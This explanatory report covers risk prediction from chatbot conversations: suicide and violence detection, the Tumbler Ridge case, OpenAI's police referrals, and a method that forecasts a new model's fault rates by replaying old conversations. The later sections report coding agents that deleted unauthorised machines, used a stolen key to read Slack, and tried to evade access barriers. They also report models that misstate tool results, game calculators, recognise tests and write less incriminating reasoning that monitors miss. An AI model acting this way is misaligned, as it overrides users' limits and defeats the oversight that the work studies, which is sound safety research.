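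Some studies make prediction look easier than it is. Researchers often compare patients who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not, sometimes in equal numbers. Spittal and colleagues found that average recall, the share of self-harm cases correctly identified, was 82% in studies of this type but 46% in studies that followed whole groups of patients. A developer that tested its detector on 100 attackers' chats and 100 ordinary ones could likewise overestimate how well it would work in practice.

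Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They found 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of these on new groups of people, but five of the 14 performed well. They also describe the argument that such models could help hospitals decide who gets scarce treatment, a decision that currently rests on clinicians' judgement alone. Spittal and colleagues would instead assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. The two reviews differ partly over what a score should be used for. A model that ranks patients fairly well could help a clinic order its waiting list but still be useless for identifying the few who will die.

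A chatbot company can follow Spittal and colleagues' advice quite cheaply by training the chatbot to respond with care to everyone who mentions suicide, without predicting which of them will act.

### What people tell ChatGPT

Most of these models used health records, insurance claims or national registries, so their results may not carry over to chat logs. Chats could be more informative than these records about some people. Ross and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans who die by suicide had a known mental health condition. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious her condition was, but she had described it to ChatGPT in exchanges that run to nearly 1,800 pages.

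OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the company's estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.8 million |
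| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The last column applies the 2025 shares to ChatGPT's current users, which assumes the shares haven't changed. NPR was still using the 0.15% figure for suicide in August 2026. The three groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially. It also acknowledged that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives.

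These figures estimate how many people show a sign, but include no record of what those people did next. If ChatGPT users die by suicide at the general rate Spittal and colleagues use, 0.01% a year, roughly two in every million die by suicide in a given week, while about 1,500 in every million show explicit signs of planning or intent. Even if everyone who died had been among those 1,500, only about one in 780 of the people showing signs would have died that week. The true share is probably lower, because some people who die by suicide never mention suicide to a chatbot.

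The other 779 may still be suffering badly, and many may need help. The calculation is only a reason not to treat the sign as a forecast of death.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated review system flagged the chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw the chats as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, so OpenAI only banned the account.

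The ban was not enough, since Van Rootselaar also had a second account. According to The Decoder, she had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI, Roblox and the police, who had once removed guns from the home, each had information about only some of the warning signs.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

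OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, according to Mint, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged conversation, the surrounding ones and any pattern over time. They pass the most serious cases to investigators, who use structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. The threshold for telling the police is still an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the date.

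Victims' families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the province could not get the shooter's conversations from the company. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

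The public may soon be able to read the chat logs that the reviewers read. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered their release, apart from narrow redactions such as tactical advice about weapons. ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the ruling, which is quoted in CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may therefore reveal as much about the model's behaviour as about the user's.

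### What one missed case can show

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar. The failure came later, when managers decided what to do about the flag, so the case is better evidence about the threshold for acting on a flag than about the detector.

The Van Rootselaar case also can't show where the threshold for calling the police should have been, because that depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming. If there were 20 such accounts, and only Van Rootselaar went on to attack anyone, calling the police about all of them would have had a precision of 5%. Many people would accept 19 needless visits to prevent eight deaths. If there were 20,000, the precision would have been 0.005%. OpenAI has not published the number of such accounts.

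Mint describes another case that OpenAI's staff debated, involving a teenager in Texas. After school, he had ChatGPT act out scenes in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun, and ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. The old threshold looks about right if judged by this case alone, but disastrous if judged only by Tumbler Ridge. People heard about Tumbler Ridge because of how it ended, and they never hear about most of the cases that end without violence.

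To measure recall, someone would have to start from a list of attackers and check which of them the detector had flagged. Mother Jones, an American magazine, describes the chats of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court. He had also asked when the student union was busiest, which plenty of students might ask. Mother Jones notes that only a few such attacks have involved chatbots, which is too few to estimate recall reliably. Even a detector with 90% recall would have about a 41% chance of missing at least one of five attackers (1 − 0.9⁵).

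### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to over 200 in a quarter

Mint reports that OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. It referred more than 200 from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, it would make more than 800 referrals a year, about 27 times the earlier maximum. Two hundred referrals a quarter is still only about one for every six million weekly users.

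The rise is consistent with the lower referral threshold OpenAI had announced, but more users, better detection or more violent conversations could also have contributed. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries they went to, or how many led to an arrest. The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but the total number of referrals is not enough to establish this.

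One of the two news reports OpenAI offered in support is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. He was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

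Nobody can observe what the farmer would have done without the referral. If the police stop a real attack before it happens, the case may look much like a false alarm. OpenAI could get some evidence by having independent investigators check a random sample of referrals for preparations outside the chat, such as a weapon or a written plan. It could also follow up a sample of cases it decided not to refer. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing such figures.

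### Should companies call the police sooner?

Some OpenAI investigators wanted far more referrals, according to Mint. People who plan mass shootings often reveal their intentions beforehand, and threat assessment specialists rely heavily on these signs when trying to prevent attacks. Several specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up the move from violent thoughts to a plan. One described half a dozen recent cases in which a chatbot had given insecure people technical information and a feeling of power.

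The arithmetic gives some support for referring users to the police earlier. A company sees only the chat, but the police may know about a gun, an earlier threat or a teacher's concerns. A flag that is nearly useless alone could be very useful when combined with that knowledge, as it might have been in Tumbler Ridge. This works only if the police check what they already know before they visit anyone.

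The opposing case includes the reasons OpenAI gave for its high threshold, which were privacy and the distress of an unannounced police visit. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports further objections. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that detectors may flag minority groups more often because of biases in their training data. She also rejects the comparison with therapists, who in some circumstances have a legal duty to warn a potential victim. Therapists are trained to judge threats and can lose their licence, whereas AI companies lack this expertise and accountability.

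Critics also worry that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. Nobody seems to have measured this, though it could affect far more people than the referrals do. If 1% of the 1.8 million people who show suicidal signs each week kept quiet instead, 18,000 people a week would not get ChatGPT's suggestion to call a helpline. How much they would lose depends on how good ChatGPT's replies are. Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged or supported a relative's suicide. A warning to Rottenberg's parents might have saved her, but she might also have told ChatGPT nothing if she had known that it could send one.

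The two sides may be closer on suicide than on violence, because many possible responses stop short of a police visit. ChatGPT can suggest a crisis line. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent after human review, without sharing the conversation. However, CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites tests in which such alerts often came late or never. In April 2026 the company also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted person for it to notify, so they would at least have agreed to the contact in advance.

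For violence, OpenAI has added responses that are less severe than a referral. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on hurting others, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. A horror writer flagged by mistake would find this annoying but could recover from it. Someone with real plans might move to another chatbot, where OpenAI could no longer see the warning signs.

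The evidence on precision supports flagging many users for gentle responses but far fewer for referral to the police. It doesn't establish how few, because that depends on how many harmless people a society is willing to frighten to stop one attack, and on numbers that OpenAI has yet to publish.

### Signals across several conversations

Barez argues that a credible threat shows up only in a pattern of behaviour over several sessions. Suppose a student tells ChatGPT on Monday that his classmates deserve to suffer, and on Thursday, in a new chat, asks when the school canteen is fullest. Thursday's question looks harmless without a record of Monday's conversation.

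OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a method for using information from one conversation in a later one. After a worrying conversation, a model trained for safety work writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT receives the summary as context and can refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation or suggest help. OpenAI uses the summaries for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and says they are not a general memory of the user.

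In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The test conversations were written to resemble dangerous situations, so the results measure how well ChatGPT responds to a pattern that was deliberately included. They can't show whether that pattern predicts what real people do.

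The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter more in a note than in a single reply because a note can affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

Combining signals can greatly improve prediction, but only if each one adds new information. If two independent signals each have a likelihood ratio of 30, their combined ratio is 30 × 30 = 900, the same as the detector in the opening example. But signals can share an innocent cause, as when a crime novelist writes a violent scene and later asks about guns. If, among people who have shown the first signal, the second is only twice as common in future attackers as in everyone else, the combined ratio is 30 × 2 = 60. At 10 attackers per million people, precision then falls from 0.9% to 0.06%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a developer has to follow people who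 showed both signals and never hurt anyone.

### Why age is easier to predict

OpenAI also uses behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. Constantin reports that the system keeps checking new signals and moves users it classifies as minors to a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

A detector for teenagers can be much more precise than one for killers because teenagers are much more common. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of adults, a false-alarm rate 100 times the one in the opening example. It would correctly flag 90,000 teenagers and wrongly flag 90,000 adults, for a precision of 50%, compared with 0.9% in that example.

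A person's age can also be checked today, whereas nobody can check a prediction of violence until the violence happens or enough time has passed. An adult whom OpenAI has wrongly classified as a teenager can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. The adult suffers some inconvenience and loss of privacy, but each correction gives OpenAI a confirmed error to learn from.

The system can mistake teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers, but corrections reveal only the second kind of error, because a 15-year-old classified as an adult has little reason to complain. Even the count of misclassified adults will be too low, since some will accept the teenage version rather than show identification. OpenAI has not published an error rate for age prediction, and Rijo notes that it has not promised to include one in its safety reports. It could measure both kinds of error by checking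 the ages of a random sample of willing users, although people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

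## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A model's rate of misbehaviour is easier to forecast than a person's violence, because a developer can check the forecast against the model's replies within weeks of release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a forecasting method called Deployment Simulation, which replays old ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves.

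### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that in January 2026 someone asked GPT-5.2 to work out the monthly payment on a mortgage. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4, due out in March, would handle requests like this. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to each message and delete the rest, so that the mortgage conversation now ends with the question.
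2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product. GPT-5.4 might do the sum, or it might run it through the web browser and call that a search.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of fault that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a model grader and have it count each known fault. The share of replies with the fault is the forecast.
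5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers write the forecast rate of a fault *c* as r_c(X → Y), where X is the new model, which writes the replies, and Y is the old model, whose conversations supply the openings. They write the rate after release as r_c(X). For misstating what a tool did, the forecast r(5.4 → 5.2) was 198.2 per 100,000 replies and the rate after release r(5.4) was 206.8, so the forecast was only about 4% too low.

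The study measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the study estimates each rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), where K is the number of faults in N replies.

The method generates only one new reply per conversation. In early experiments, continuing the conversations for longer did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

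### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The study used 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

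For nine of the content faults, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts. That test is deliberately hard because it uses real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine faults over three releases gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

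The gap is partly due to the extremism prompts, which none of the models failed. The hard prompts therefore showed no change in all three releases, and the researchers counted each as a miss. In the 10 cases where the hard prompts predicted a rise or fall, the simulation still did better, but only by nine correct predictions to seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, about as often as a coin toss would be.

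The simulation's only wrong prediction among the large changes was for sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the actual rate rose by about two-thirds.

### How close were the predicted rates?

Across 60 forecasts (20 faults in each of three releases), predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 as equal to a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly 10 times larger.

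Some faults are always common and others always rare, so anyone who knows which is which will get a high correlation. This makes the correlation of 0.91 less impressive than it sounds. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the real rates is about 0.88. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87.

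Williams and colleagues tested this "no change" assumption formally, and the simulation did not beat it. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
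| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about tools tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the rate instead tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

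To compare whole sets of forecasts, they used a score called the negative log-likelihood:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the predicted rate, and K is again the number of faults in N replies. A forecast's score is higher (worse) the less likely the real count would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better than the "no change" forecast on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (a test of whether it was better gave a p-value of 0.66).

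This score gives a lot of weight to common faults, and the simulation would have come out ahead if not for its bad forecast for one of them, false facts. It would still have been slightly behind if calculator hacking were excluded. Nobody should drop a fault after seeing the results, but this average is weak evidence in either direction because removing a single fault can reverse it.

The researchers also point out that the simulation did better where it matters most. It came closer than "no change" on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that stayed fairly stable. However, choosing only the faults that changed guarantees that "no change" is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 every time, and a developer can't know before release which faults those will be.

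Even if the simulation's forecasts are no better on average than assuming no change, developers can use it to find new problems before release, which they cannot do by assuming no change. OpenAI, for example, could have investigated the false claims about tools before releasing the model.

### Were these really forecasts?

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

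The original March forecasts did not clearly beat a forecast of no change (p = 0.64) or rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The final version beat the hard-prompt estimates, scoring better on six of nine faults (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the real rates, and it warns against treating the result as confirmation.

Publishing all of this makes the work more credible. One correction weakened the case for the researchers' own method. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" prediction look much worse than it was.

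### Changed users or an unfaithful test?

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference between that replay and the real rate must come from the test environment or chance, because the model and the conversations are the same. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

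r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right shows the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones, and the second shows the effect of the test environment. These effects can cancel out. If old conversations double the predicted rate and a poor environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Old conversations alone would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed.

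This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how people will change. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released only a few months apart. A release that gave ChatGPT a new ability, or attracted a different kind of user, could make old conversations much less useful for predicting its behaviour. Fault rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical fault, this variation was larger than the change between models, though some of it may have come from OpenAI adjusting the model's standing instructions.

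OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, shows the method in regular use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the environment introduced a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and GPT-5.5 to cancel out errors common to both. It forecast that Sol would produce about 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, both from very low rates. OpenAI treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many faults at once, so a few of the changes it reported could be noise.

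OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The fifth step, checking the forecast after release, distinguishes this method from an ordinary test. A developer that keeps improving its simulation should also keep a working copy of the old version so that it can still check its past forecasts.

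### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Another weakness of conventional tests is that a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then misbehave with real users. Using real conversations might avoid this problem.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognises that it is being tested. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor read the reasoning that the model writes before it replies, looking for explicit statements that its behaviour was being tested and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the model.

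| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a behaviour test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Tests of coding, mathematics and other abilities | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

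GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 20 real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It correctly identified about 99% or more of each kind of conventional test. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at almost the same rate as real ones.

The 99% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the copy of GPT-5.2 was asked directly and mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model that recognises a mathematics exam will not necessarily behave differently in it. The figures for scheming tests are more worrying, because GPT-5.2 often raised the possibility that it was being tested without being asked. The monitor rated the influence of such thoughts on the model's decisions from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.14 in those tests and below 0.001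 in real conversations.

The simulated conversations had slightly lower rates than the real ones on all three measures. One possible explanation, given in a reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, is that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and this happened less in simulations that did not imitate tools.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

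Tool calls are the hardest part of a conversation to replay, because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands and OpenAI can't rebuild every file and server as it was. OpenAI also can't run an untested model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. If the agent asks for a list of files, the second model writes what the computer would probably have returned. They gave it four aids:

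- The record of the original task, so that the same command gets the same result, including failures such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where some commands can run for real.
- A searchable database of commands and results from other tasks.
- Access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. They gave a judge, GPT-5.4, the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time before the second model had these aids, and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would be wrong 50% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both models over eight rounds, so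 a different judge might still find clues that this one missed. In the GPT-5.6 report, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

The first model will probably also behave like the original agent only for a while. If it takes a very different approach to a task, the original agent's record is much less useful, and the second model has to invent more of the results.

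The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. In one real case, an employee authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and wiped work from those without asking. The observed increase is useful confirmation of the prediction, but the simulation had an advantage over an ordinary forecast because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

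OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of these tasks. The monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

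The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to put down to chance, but it may not carry over to real use. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The original records came from several models, so differences between models, rather than the simulation, may explain some of that gap. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

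That check works only if a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Astra puts less into words than earlier models did, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher than measured. The flags have the same problem, because the monitor judged misbehaviour largely from the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

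Other tests suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it tried to get around it in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for Sol. But those were conventional tests, which a model can recognise even more easily than simulated conversations. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the close match between real and simulated conversations in the GPT-5.2 study may not last.

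### Faults too rare to appear

A replay can find only the faults that occur in its sample. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen conversations contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a developer with 100,000 conversations would expect three cases and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance drops quickly for rarer faults.

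| True rate | Expected cases in 100,000 conversations | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

By the same calculation, if 100,000 conversations contain no case of a fault, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.003%, but not that it is zero. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, a fault in one conversation in 10 million would occur about 120 times a week. OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

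A handful of cases also gives only a rough estimate of how often a fault occurs. If a developer finds 10 cases in a sample, the average number in samples of that size could be anywhere from about five to 18. When faults are this rare, the grader's false flags may outnumber the real cases.

New kinds of fault are even harder to predict, because nobody has written a grader for them. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This is the same rate as in the example above, but the standard was stricter. Such a fault should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and they assumed that their audit would detect any fault that appeared at least 10 times. The audit found nothing new, but the evidence that it is this sensitive is thin. They showed that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that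 fault was fairly common and they already knew about it.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages and recommends red teaming for anything rarer. Developers could also oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. Neither more conversations nor better sampling will help with a fault that depends on a feature that was unavailable to users in the old conversations.

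### What outsiders can do without private data

Independent researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so they have to use public ones. The largest such test used WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations. Volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 public chats. They work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with the real rates of misalignment. They had good reason to expect the prediction to fail, because the chats were two to three years old, about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

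The forecasts were rough but informative. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. In the study by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the five models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing GPT-5.1 with WildChat also produced calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although the models in the original chats did not have that fault.

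An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn which faults are common and which are rare. But it would be a poor way to judge which of two models is less prone to a particular fault, because that judgement would be wrong more than a third of the time.

WildChat is worst at predicting faults that involve longer tasks and tool use, such as false claims about finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such faults were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight dishonesty faults, which include these six, though they may have calculated the two figures differently. The weakness is plausible because a model has few chances to misreport an hour of work in a short chat from 2023. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where people do far less long or tool-based work than in Codex.

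Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonest faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A larger increase is to be expected there, because the grader has to judge from a confident answer whether the model had doubts.

A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and the resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But they could check WildChat against real use only for OpenAI's models. Because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, it may represent the users of other chatbots less well. Other developers could show whether it does by publishing the same comparison for their own models, without releasing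 any private conversations.

### What happens after the reply

A replay of a past conversation ends with the new model's reply, and the user never answers it. If the model tells a widower that it will miss him, a grader can count the reply as encouraging emotional reliance, but the replay can't show whether he would have stayed up until 4 a.m. talking to the model.

The old model's earlier replies also limit the test, because they remain in each replayed conversation. If the new model would have claimed to be conscious in its third reply, the next 20 messages might have gone very differently. A replay that starts from the twentieth message would miss this, because the new model continues from the old model's sober answers. Longer replays did not improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts counted faults in single replies. Delusions and dependence can develop over weeks, and someone would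 have to invent the user's messages to replay a conversation that long.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for the behaviours most directly related to psychological harm. OpenAI predicted that the model would encourage harmful reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. It also predicted that 3.1 of every 100,000 replies would reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and the actual rate was 5.2.

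Even a perfect forecast of a model's replies would not show how many people received them. At the observed rate, 100 million replies would include about 32,000 that encouraged reliance. These could go to 32,000 people once each, or to 320 people 100 times each, and the second case would be far more worrying. The researchers could not distinguish between these cases because they had removed the account identifiers.

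## What does this use of data do to users' privacy, and what protects it?

Removing account identifiers from old conversations protected the people who wrote them, but it limited what OpenAI's researchers could learn. Most ways of protecting users limit safety testers similarly.

### Four ways to harm a user

Suppose the widower has told his chatbot how much he drinks. He has never mentioned depression, and no doctor has diagnosed it.

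The most obvious harm is exposure, when someone else reads what a user typed. That reader could be an employee, a thief, a lawyer in someone else's lawsuit, or the user's daughter. Many conversations contain enough to identify the person who wrote them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used an automated auditor to check 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The auditor rated about 10% as containing details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

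A company can also infer things that a user never said, such as an illness, an age or an intention. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues' results for depressive symptoms suggest that even the chatbot's side of the log may contain clues to the widower's health. Wrong inferences also do harm. Because today's signals are weak, a company that labelled people "at risk" would mislabel many of them, and people who didn't know about the label couldn't ask for a correction.

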